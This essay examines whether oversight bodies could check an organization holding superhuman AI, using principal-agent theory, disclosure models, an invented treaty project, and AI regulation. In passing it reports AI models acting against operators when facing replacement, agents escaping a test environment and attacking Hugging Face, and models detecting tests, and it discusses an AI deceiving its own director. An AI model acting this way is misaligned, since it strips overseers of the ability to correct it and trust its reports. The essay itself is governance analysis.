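# Could human oversight bodies check an organization that has superhuman AI?

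## What oversight bodies do, and what superhuman AI would change

Oversight means that people outside a powerful organization's chain of command check what it does. Parliamentary committees question ministers, auditors examine accounts, inspectors visit plants and laboratories, ombudsmen take up complaints from the public, and courts rule on whether officials kept within the law. These bodies have very different powers, but they all assume that a competent outsider with access to the right papers and people can find out and judge what an organization did.

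Superhuman AI puts that assumption in doubt. The term means AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for oversight, including research, strategy, persuasion and computer security. If an organization had such AI and its overseers did not, it could plan, argue and hide things better than any inspector could.

Recent tests suggest that the question could matter soon. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on this British government body's research on more than 30 advanced systems, found AI becoming competitive with human experts in a growing number of domains. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had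 broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help or an entry point planted by the designers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's account of the test, reports that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The test conditions favored the model, because no security team was watching, a setup error gave it a head start, and its safeguards were off. The last condition is less reassuring than it sounds, since a developer can also run its own model without safeguards.

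### Delegating to someone who knows more

Economists and political scientists treat oversight as part of a *principal–agent relation*. A principal hands a task to an agent, and the agent, by doing the task, learns things the principal does not know. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes the two forms of this information gap. With *hidden information*, the agent knows something relevant before the two sides make a deal, as the seller of a used car knows its faults. With *hidden action*, the principal cannot see what the agent does afterwards, as an employer often cannot see who is working hard. *Agency loss* is the difference between the result the principal wanted and the result it got.

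The usual remedy is to tie the agent's reward to something the principal can see. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold miner whose effort the employer cannot observe. A good strike brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500, and the chance of a good strike is two-thirds if the miner works hard and one-third if he shirks. On a fixed wage he shirks, so the employer pays as little as possible, which in the example is nothing, and expects 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good strike is enough to make him work hard, and it raises the expected profit to 2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433. The employer still doesn't need to observe the miner's effort, but she must be able to tell a good strike from a poor one. A principal may be unable to judge results in this way when the agent delivers AI research or a security plan.

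It is less obvious that a cleverer agent makes agency loss worse. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) points out that the large economic literature on agency problems has not found smarter agents more troublesome, other things being equal, and that its models typically assume perfectly rational agents anyway. In *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) report that they searched at length for models with a weaker principal and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The great majority of models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, and most assume that courts will enforce whatever contract the two sides sign. Carlier and Davidson do not explain how they searched, so two may be an undercount. Still, economists have hardly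 studied weaker principals, so their work offers little reassurance about them.

Hanson's list of what makes agency problems harder includes agents whose information and actions are more hidden, who are more unique, and who can coordinate more easily. All three conditions would apply to an organization that alone had superhuman AI, with many copies of it working together.

### From accountability to five steps

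Some overseers are not principals, meaning they have not delegated power to those they oversee. Voters delegate to a parliament, a parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each answers to whoever delegated to it. But a court has delegated nothing to the official who appears before it. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) therefore defines accountability without requiring delegation, as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*, which is whoever is entitled to question the actor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) labels these three parts transparency, answerability and sanctionability.

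Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because an organization can publish everything without any particular body having to scrutinize it. The organization must also face possible consequences, even if none are ever imposed; otherwise it is only volunteering information. These consequences need not be formal penalties. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they secure redress by exposing a fault and leaving parliament to put pressure on the minister.

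Three parts are too coarse to show where AI would affect oversight. Overseers have to obtain information, understand it, detect any breach, reach an independent judgement and impose consequences. Obtaining information is separate from understanding it, since a committee may hold every document and understand none of them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat understanding as a condition of any meaningful oversight and call the ability to detect failures its *sine qua non*. An audit of the logs is useful only if the auditor can work out from them what happened. Judgement is separate from detection, since an inspector may notice something odd and still accept the organization's explanation because nobody else can offer a different one. Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, gives a similar list: establishing facts, assigning responsibility,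 applying standards to conduct and building the capability to sanction.

### Oversight and control

People often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, including in regulation. Manheim and Homewood distinguish them mainly by timing and purpose. Control happens before or during an operation and is meant to prevent failure. Oversight happens after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, and is meant to find failures, repair them, or give managers a reason to avoid the next one. For example, the mechanism that regulates a car's fuel injection is a control, and it has to be automatic because no human could react in time. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it is exercising oversight. Adversarial testing before release is a borderline case. Manheim and Homewood count it as oversight, but add that it prevents failures only if someone has a control for acting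 on the findings.

Bovens uses "control" more broadly, for any way of having power over an organization, including accountability. The narrower sense is more useful for AI because it highlights that checking afterwards helps only as far as someone can reverse the damage or make up for it. An auditor can get a misstated budget corrected the following year, but nobody can call back a stolen copy of an AI system. A shutdown switch held by outsiders would be control in the narrower sense, as would any other limit on what the organization is able to do in the first place.

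### An invented treaty project

This example is invented, but it loosely resembles real proposals for an international project to build advanced AI. Nine states sign a treaty and set up a joint laboratory under a director. The treaty forbids the laboratory from doing secret work for any single member state. The states jointly employ sixty inspectors, who may enter the laboratory's sites and read its records. A parliamentary assembly of 120 members meets four times a year. It votes on the budget, questions the director and can dismiss her. Most of the daily work is done by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves. Together they take a million logged actions a day.

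| Step | What it asks of the project's overseers |
|---|---|
| Obtain information | The inspectors receive the full logs, and not a version that the director's staff have edited. |
| Understand it | They can tell what a given experiment or piece of code is for. |
| Detect breaches | They find the few actions that secretly served one member state. |
| Judge independently | They can test the director's explanation without relying on the project's own AI to do it. |
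| Impose consequences | The assembly cuts the budget or dismisses the director, and the decision takes effect. |

A million actions a day comes to about 16,700 for each of the sixty inspectors. If they did nothing else for eight hours a day, they would have 1.7 seconds per entry, and some 91 million entries would accumulate between sessions of the assembly. Volume alone need not prevent oversight, since auditors of large banks do not read every transaction either. The volume is a more serious problem when the entries record work that no inspector could have done.

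Having nine principals creates a problem that has nothing to do with AI. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative bodies that monitor one agency. The body that monitors does all the work, but the others learn what it finds. Depending on how much effort monitoring takes, each body may therefore leave it to the rest, and the agency then gets less scrutiny than they would jointly want. A common inspectorate partly solves this problem, but the nine states must still agree to pay for it, and each would prefer that the other eight paid.

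### Missing knowledge and missing ability

The inspectors face two disadvantages. The first is *information asymmetry*, where the organization knows things about its own conduct that its overseers do not. The natural remedy is disclosure. Rost gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep consulting it, with mandatory warnings about its limits, even though its workings were a trade secret. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so an ordinary expert could have examined it if the developer had disclosed how it worked.

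*Radical capability asymmetry* is a gap in capability so wide that overseers cannot independently evaluate the organization's work even when they see all of it. Rost contrasts it with the bounded gap between a central bank and a legislature. The bankers know more about monetary policy, but legislators with a few economists on their staff can check whether inflation met its target, weigh the governor's testimony, and replace the bank's leaders. One of these checks can be weak while the others still work, but Rost argues that under a radical gap they all fail together.

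Rost's argument concerns an AI that itself holds public authority, whereas in the treaty project people hold the authority and the AI works for them. His definition of radical asymmetry still applies, because it depends on what the overseer can evaluate. But Rost names no threshold. He calls the gap radical once it undermines mechanisms that work under smaller gaps, so it would be circular to say that oversight of the project must fail because the asymmetry is radical. Whether it is radical has to be determined for each oversight task, and the answer may differ between, for example, reading a budget and reading a research plan.

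### Whom the AI obeys

Suppose first that the project's AI does what the director and her colleagues want. They are then responsible for any breach, and the AI is the tool they use to commit or hide it. This is the main case because it would remain even if engineers had fully solved the problem of making AI follow instructions. Rost similarly assumes an AI that at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and still finds serious failures of governance. Traditional oversight tools still have some use in this case, because at least a few people know what happened. A committee can question them under oath, one of them may talk to a journalist, and all of them have careers to lose.

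If the AI misleads the director as well, she can testify honestly and still be wrong. No whistleblower will come forward, because no human knows there is anything to report, and dismissing her would not remove the cause. Rauba and colleagues list several reasons why the people in charge of an AI system may know less than they think. The system has processed material that they have not seen, the numbers inside it are very hard to interpret, and its explanation for a decision may have been produced after the fact. They also cite simulated tests in which models acted against their operators when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the operators' goals.

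Related incidents have occurred outside simulations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AI agents in one of the institute's own security tests took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. It describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. Overstepping a task differs from deceiving whoever set it, so these incidents are only indirect evidence for the second case. They do show that operators of current systems, including a specialist government body, do not always get the behaviour they intended.

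In the second case, the director relies on the AI's account roughly as the inspectors rely on hers, so the overseers are one step further from the facts. The overseers may also be unable to tell which case they are in. An inspector who finds a false entry in the log does not yet know whether the director ordered it or believed it too.

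## How overseers depend on what the organization tells them

When an inspector at the treaty project checks the log, she is reading what the project wrote. Most oversight works this way. A tax office starts from the taxpayer's return, a drug regulator from the manufacturer's trial results, and a parliamentary committee from papers that a ministry drafted. Overseers rely on these records mainly because it is cheaper. The organization is present whenever something happens and already keeps records for its own purposes, whereas overseers would need almost as many people as it has to see everything for themselves.

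Careful overseers look for a second source. A financial auditor, for example, reads a company's ledger and also asks its bank for the balance. Without a second source like the bank, checking can achieve less than it appears to. The project's inspectors could draw 1,000 log entries at random from the million recorded in a day and trace each one to the work it describes. They would probably notice a widespread fault in the entries, but they could never find an action that the log leaves out.

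### Reports that overseers can check

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who can withhold information about their products but cannot lie, because buyers can check any claim. Buyers can therefore infer that a seller who stays silent is hiding something unfavorable.

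Suppose the treaty project scores a new model's safety from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the assembly grants the project more freedom the safer it believes the model to be. If the director always kept quiet, the assembly would assume the average score, 50, so she would gain by publishing any score above 50. Once the assembly expects this, it will take silence to mean a score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so she should publish anything above 25 as well. The argument repeats until only a director with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing, so the assembly learns the score even if it has no power to demand it.

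For this to work, the assembly must be able to check a published score and must also know that a score exists. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unfavorable results can stay hidden if the audience is unsure whether there is a result. In the example, if there is an even chance that nobody ran the test, the director can hide every score below about 41, because she may be silent only because she has no score. Even if the assembly is 90 percent sure that she has one, she can hide scores below 24. A rule that requires the project to run a particular test by a particular date is therefore useful before anyone reads the result, because a missing test can no longer explain the director's silence.

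### Reports that they cannot check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) deals with the opposite case, where the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check it. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. In the standard example, the right amount of freedom for the project is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and only the director knows it. The assembly wants to set that level, but the director wants slightly more, by a fixed amount *b*, her bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level set and the level it wanted.

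Exact reports cannot survive here. If the assembly believed every number, the director would add *b* to it, and if the assembly subtracted *b* again, she would add more. Rough reports sometimes can. Let her say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *a*. On hearing "low" the assembly picks the middle of the lower range, *a*/2, and on hearing "high" it picks (1 + *a*)/2. She will report honestly only if, when the true number lies exactly on the line, she does not care which word she uses. The level she wants at that point, *a* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the assembly's two responses:

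*a* + *b* = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" reports is at 0.3, and the assembly sets 0.15 after a "low" report and 0.65 after a "high" one. This bias allows at most two distinguishable messages, because three would require a bias below one-twelfth. With a bias of 0.25, the line is at zero, so there is no range left for "low" and the assembly sets 0.5 whatever the director reports.

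A biased source can still be useful. At a bias of 0.1, a report of either "low" or "high" reduces the assembly's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031. "Low" is more precise because it covers a range of 0.3, while "high" covers 0.7. An organization's admission that it needs tight limits is therefore more informative than its assurance that it does not.

Crawford and Sobel assume that both sides reason perfectly, so a cleverer director would not change these numbers. Superhuman AI matters because it reduces the number of claims that overseers can check. A safety score that inspectors can reproduce on their own equipment is a verifiable claim, the kind that Grossman and Milgrom model. A score on a test that only the project's AI can set and mark is cheap talk, even if it comes with detailed results. So is a record that the inspectors receive in full but cannot understand. The overseers may also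 misjudge the director's bias, which Crawford and Sobel's model assumes they know.

### A court that relied on the agency it supervised

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorizes secret surveillance and usually hears only the government's side. In May 2006 it allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, on condition that analysts searched them only for numbers they had reasonable, explainable grounds to suspect of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing incoming records every day with an "alert list" of numbers. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers then on the list, about 11 percent, had met the court's standard. In its earlier reports to the court, the NSA had described the list as if every number had met that standard.

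Judge Reggie Walton's order of March 2, 2009 concluded that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He required the NSA to get the court's approval for each search unless a life was in immediate danger, and the court did not let the agency approve searches itself again until September. The NSA had argued that it thought the restriction covered only archived records, not incoming ones, which Walton did not find credible. But the agency also told the court that no single person had fully understood the technical side of the system, so at least some of the false reports may have come from people who believed them.

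The court did not know about the breach for more than two and a half years, and then learned of it from government lawyers. Any judge who had known what was on the list would have seen the problem, and the court had the power to restrict the program, as it later did. In a 2013 statement to *The Washington Post* about the court's general position, Walton said it was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information that is provided" to it and could not investigate noncompliance itself. In 2011 another of its judges, John Bates, counted three disclosures of substantial misrepresentations about major collection programs in under three years. The government reported all three itself, so the count leaves out any that it missed or kept quiet about.

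### Inspectors with a list of sites

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed a nuclear weapons program in Iraq. Iraq declared what nuclear material it had and where, and the inspectors visited those places to check that none was missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a research center the inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings not on their list. They uncovered the program only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere.

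Before the war, the agency had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used this right to visit an undeclared site. To request such a visit, it would have needed a reason and a specific location, which a system based on declarations did not provide.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to accept. Those that do must declare far more, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may pick up traces of uranium or plutonium. Sampling had already proved useful in North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once. The agency's analysis of samples pointed to several occasions, and North Korea then refused access to two sites that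 could have settled the question.

The Additional Protocol still starts from what a state declares, but it gives inspectors evidence that can contradict the declaration. Data centers provide less such evidence. Electricity use and chip deliveries can show that someone is computing on a large scale, but not which model is running or what it is doing.

### AI systems that never leave the building

Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors examine an AI system once a company releases it. None of them sees a system that the company uses in its own work without releasing it, a practice called *internal deployment*. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these systems often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. Internal systems may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and call on other AI systems.

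Regulators normally establish that a law covers an activity before they demand documents about it. When a developer uses an AI system only internally, the facts that would show whether the law applies, such as the system's capabilities and use, are in documents regulators cannot yet demand. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is about the deepest access possible. But officials would first have to know whom to ask, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only to systems made available outside the developer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar criticism in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* and proposes requiring companies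 to disclose systems before training or internal use begins.

A registration duty is meant to let overseers know whom to ask. New York's RAISE Act of 2025 has one, and so does the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the largest AI developers. The bill was introduced on July 23 and referred to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The table compares its July text with California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and with the EU's AI Act and accompanying code of practice.

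| | SB 53 | EU rules | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to come forward | No registration; the state has to identify developers itself | Providers notify the European Commission of models above a computing threshold, but how far the Act reaches models kept in-house is untested | Large developers register their names, offices, owners and contacts, but not their models |
| Routine reports on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | A high-level safety framework; detailed model reports come with market release | Summary of risk assessments every quarter, or on another agreed schedule |
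| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | At any stage of a model's life | Within 72 hours |
| Outside checks | None on whether the summaries are accurate | Officials can request further documents | Yearly audit; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier |

Registration under the FRONTIER Act would tell officials that a company exists, which they already know for the leading developers, but not whether it runs five internal models or fifty. The treaty project's inspectors have the same problem. They know about the laboratory because nine states built it, but they cannot ask for the test results of a model they have never heard of.

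Summaries also go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, training it further on internal data and connecting it to new tools. By March its capabilities may be quite different. Yet under SB 53 the company itself decides when a change is large enough to disclose, and it can treat each small change as immaterial. The next quarterly report will then contain a summary without the test data officials would need to judge it. SB 53 also calls for a risk review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but it does not define "extensively".

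An outside auditor with access to systems and staff can find a model that nobody reported. According to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Illinois has enacted the first mandatory annual third-party audits of large AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to systems and staff, but it would also let developers forbid them from copying material or taking notes. It would sensibly require the licensed verifiers of the largest developers to describe in their reports any material limit on what they could see.

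### An internal assessor that the organization can dissolve

Outsiders who cannot assess a system rely on people inside who can. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a team called Preparedness to evaluate and forecast dangerous capabilities and help protect against them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes that account and OpenAI's response that the team still exists, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement who all report to the company's head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

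The change may even be an improvement. TNW notes that a central risk team's warnings can end up filed rather than acted on, and that specialists who sit beside the engineers may have more influence. OpenAI also slowed work on its next model in August, after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the company's own critical threshold. The difficulty for an outside overseer is that OpenAI could make the change on its own authority, and that a newspaper's sources and a spokesperson disagreed even about whether the team still exists.

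Overseers also depend on the organization to learn about incidents. Weeks before the reorganization, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open-source AI. According to TNW, what regulators and reporters know about the attack comes from OpenAI's disclosure at a security conference. The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favor, but it also means that officials were relying on the company to choose to disclose it.

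An oversight body could ask for notice before an organization moves or disbands its team of risk assessors. The FRONTIER Act comes close to requiring this. A developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a "material modification" to its safety framework, which includes a significant change in how it assesses catastrophic risk. But the justification would come after the change, and whether a reorganization would count as a material modification depends on regulations that nobody has written.

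### Ways to learn more than the organization volunteers

Oversight usually starts with powers to compel records. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for going beyond fixed rules and giving officials both information-gathering powers and wide discretion, as some other regulators have. Because officials can misuse discretion, the paper would reserve this approach for cases where nothing else can achieve the aim, and it includes the leading AI developers among those cases. Discretion helps when supervisors don't know what to ask, since they can follow a hint from one document to the next. It helps more if developers must also keep a full inventory of models in use, because an inspector who finds an unlisted model has then found a breach and does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. Kwon and Casper suggest one workable cut-off for coverage, the total computing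 power that a system has used in operation. Officials could verify this more easily than a company's description of what the system is for, although it may be a poor measure of danger.

Set events can also trigger reports, so overseers don't have to request them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes three triggers for a government-run project to build AI at or above human level: a regular date, a set increase in computing power, and the appearance of any capability on a prepared list. She measures computing power as *effective compute*, which also counts gains from better algorithms. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a project reported at these intervals, 64-fold growth in effective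 compute would trigger six reports under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants projects to report a capability well before it reaches the threshold for halting work, so that there is time to react. For urgent cases she points to CRITIC, an American system for sending intelligence warnings to the president, which cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. Under her proposal, technical teams would report to the project's own leadership, board and auditors, so a treaty would have to add the inspectors to the list of recipients. Reports triggered by a capability depend most on the project's honesty, because the project has to look for the capability and recognize it before it can report it. Outsiders can tell when a scheduled report is due, and they may be able to measure chip use themselves.

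Resident inspectors depend least on the organization's written reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, where, as Kwon and Casper note, they have real-time access to monitoring data. Someone who works on the site every day can also notice things that the required reports don't cover, such as a busy room with no listed purpose. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would similarly embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, though most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In a data center, however, being on site is of little use by itself. Inspectors would need their own view of which jobs are running on which chips, taken from equipment that the organization cannot alter. They might also grow too close to the people they work with, which is why the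 nuclear commission limits how long an inspector stays at one plant.

Penalties for false statements make an organization's reports somewhat more credible by making lying costly, but the expected cost depends on the chance of being caught. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day. If a false report stood for a year and a court counted every day, the maximum penalty would be $365 million. If the chance of detection were 5 percent, the expected penalty would be about $18 million. The bill's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $9.1 million a day, so the expected penalty would equal about two days' spending for the smallest company in that tier. Detection may depend on insiders, whom Kwon and Casper consider possibly the only reliable source, but insiders are in a difficult position. CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety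 warnings* (2026) covers one dispute over their treatment.

The July bill also leaves the quarterly summaries on internal use out of its main ban on false statements, which covers the public reports that accompany a model's release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions a further ban on material misrepresentations, but in the part of the bill on outside verifiers. General federal law partly fills the gap, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a crime. SB 53 is broader and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in general.

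Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act excuse statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. That is fair to honest people, but it means a director would not be penalized for passing on her AI's false account if she had good reason to believe it. A duty to preserve the original logs and test results would help more in that case, since investigators could at least trace where the account went wrong.

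## How overseers judge work they could not do themselves

Suppose the treaty project hides nothing. The inspectors receive the complete logs, code, test results and plans for the next model, and can question anyone on the staff. They still have to decide whether the director's account of the work is right, and they may not understand much of that work.

### Where disclosure stops helping

Disclosure can remove secrecy, but Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that other obstacles take over as AI becomes more capable relative to its overseers. He examines six existing arrangements and finds a different kind of opacity in each. The sentencing program COMPAS is a trade secret. The US drug regulator has authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and its staff could understand any one of them but struggle to keep up with them all. In the EU, standards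 bodies translate legal terms such as "fairness" into technical specifications, and the meaning can change in the process. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but there is nothing similar to count when assessing an AI system's abilities. Some AI models recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. Where companies write, run and interpret their own safety rules, no outsider is in a position to judge.

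Rost thinks that whether disclosure works as oversight depends mainly on whether the overseen party can adapt to it, as an AI model does when it recognizes a test. He expects that overseers could still govern a powerful climate model through disclosure, because it does not react to them. That seems too optimistic when the overseen party is far more capable than its overseers. A research plan does not react to its readers either, but they may still be unable to understand it. Rost acknowledges this problem in his discussion.

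His evidence for the overall pattern is thin, as he acknowledges. He rated all six cases himself. The most capable systems in his sample are also under the weakest rules, so either their capability or the weak rules could explain why their oversight looks worst.

### Choosing which expert to believe

People who cannot follow a piece of work can ask an expert, but experts disagree. Suppose the project's chief scientist tells the assembly that a new training method is safe, and an outside professor says it is dangerous. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two such people without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use. The last column of the table discusses how much each is worth if the chief scientist has superhuman AI to help her and the professor does not.

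| Evidence | How a novice can use it | If one expert has superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Notice which expert leaves objections unanswered | Weak, since the AI can supply an answer to any objection |
| Agreement from other experts | Count them, unless they copy one another | Weak if the others are copies of the same AI |
| Ratings and credentials | Ask other experts who is competent | Weak beyond the level that human examiners can mark |
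| Interests and biases | Ask who gains from being believed | Still useful |
| Track record | Compare earlier predictions with events | Still useful for claims that outsiders can eventually check |

Goldman is cautious about treating a good debate performance as evidence of expertise, because a well-coached witness can seem better informed than she is. Coaching by a superhuman AI would make this evidence even less reliable, although a debate between two AI systems of similar strength might restore some of its value.

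Agreement among experts is easy to overrate when they did not reach their views independently. Suppose the assembly thinks the method equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and expects any expert to judge such questions correctly 80 percent of the time. One expert's assurance then raises the probability that the method is safe from 50 to 80 percent. A second expert who independently reached the same view raises it to 94 percent. If the second expert only repeats the first, it stays at 80 percent, even if a thousand more do the same. Under Goldman's condition, a second opinion counts only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when she is right than when she is wrong. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so approval from ten thousand of the project's agents may be little more evidence of safety than approval from one.

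In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's formal argument and denies that the principle holds in general, though he agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea. Even if he is right about people, a copy of a model, unlike a human follower, has not chosen whom to follow.

The assembly can ask about interests without understanding training methods. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research that found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of papers funded by nonprofits and 5 percent of papers funded by drug companies. Companies may also fund research on more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

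Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day can see whether the forecast was right. Rost thinks that even track records fail as evidence for the most advanced AI, because it has no community of equals to be measured against and earns its record largely in tests that it can learn to game. This goes too far, because software that works is a success outside any test, and rival developers can challenge each other's results. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the flow of fluids in September 2026, and that a mathematician at its competitor Anthropic and a university colleague announced a stronger one in November.

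If a treaty project alone had the best AI, it would have no such rivals. Its track record would also cover only the claims that outsiders could later check. An organization that wanted to mislead its overseers could tell the truth about those and lie about the rest.

### Who really decides

Overseers who cannot judge a proposal often end up approving it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, an agent and his superior each try to find out what the possible projects would bring. The agent succeeds with probability *e* and the superior with probability *E*. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only he succeeds, she approves whatever he proposes, because she might do worse by choosing for herself. The agent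 therefore makes the decision with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If the agent has a 0.95 chance of being informed and the overseer has a 0.6 chance, the agent effectively makes 0.4 × 0.95 = 38 percent of the decisions. If the overseer's chance falls to 0.05, the agent's share rises to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, even though the overseer's legal powers haven't changed.

How much she loses depends on how far their interests overlap. Suppose her favorite project is worth 100 to her, and ignore the cost of finding it. If the agent's favorite is worth 80 to her on average, the fall in her knowledge lowers her expected benefit from about 90 to 77. If his favorite is worth only 20, her expected benefit drops from about 68 to 23.

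A good agent also gives a superior less reason to stay informed. In the model, her gain from a little more effort is proportional to 1 − *αe*, where *α* is the overlap in interests. With an overlap of 0.8, if the agent improves from *e* = 0.5 to *e* = 0.95, that gain falls from 0.60 to 0.24. So the treaty assembly might sensibly let its technical staff shrink after years of good advice from the project, and then be unable to notice when the advice got worse. Aghion and Tirole also find that a superior with an urgent decision will make only a cursory check.

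They also point out that close supervision leads agents to put less effort into finding good projects, because the agents expect to be overruled. This argument for leaving experts alone is weaker if they have AI that can research every option with little effort.

In this model, an uninformed superior rationally approves the agent's favorite project because it never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. An overseer of dangerous research cannot assume that. But Aghion and Tirole point out that if some projects would harm the superior, she can still withhold approval until the agent produces verifiable evidence that his would not. Uninformed overseers therefore keep some real power, as long as they are willing to refuse and someone can check the evidence.

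### Checking a proof that nobody yet understands

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If all the project's work were like this, its inspectors could check it with far less ability than its AI has.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Williams, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. One person reading a line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost 3,000 days to read it.

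The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several checking programs had accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written independently in other programming languages. One of these programs took only about 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

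None of this required anyone to understand the argument. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own computer checks finished on November 21. The next day, his readable guide to the proof was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

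Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool made by the company whose AI had found the proof. The verdict depends on checking programs that anyone can run. An auditor would object if it depended on Claude Code's assessment instead. Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat the work.

### What an exact statement leaves out

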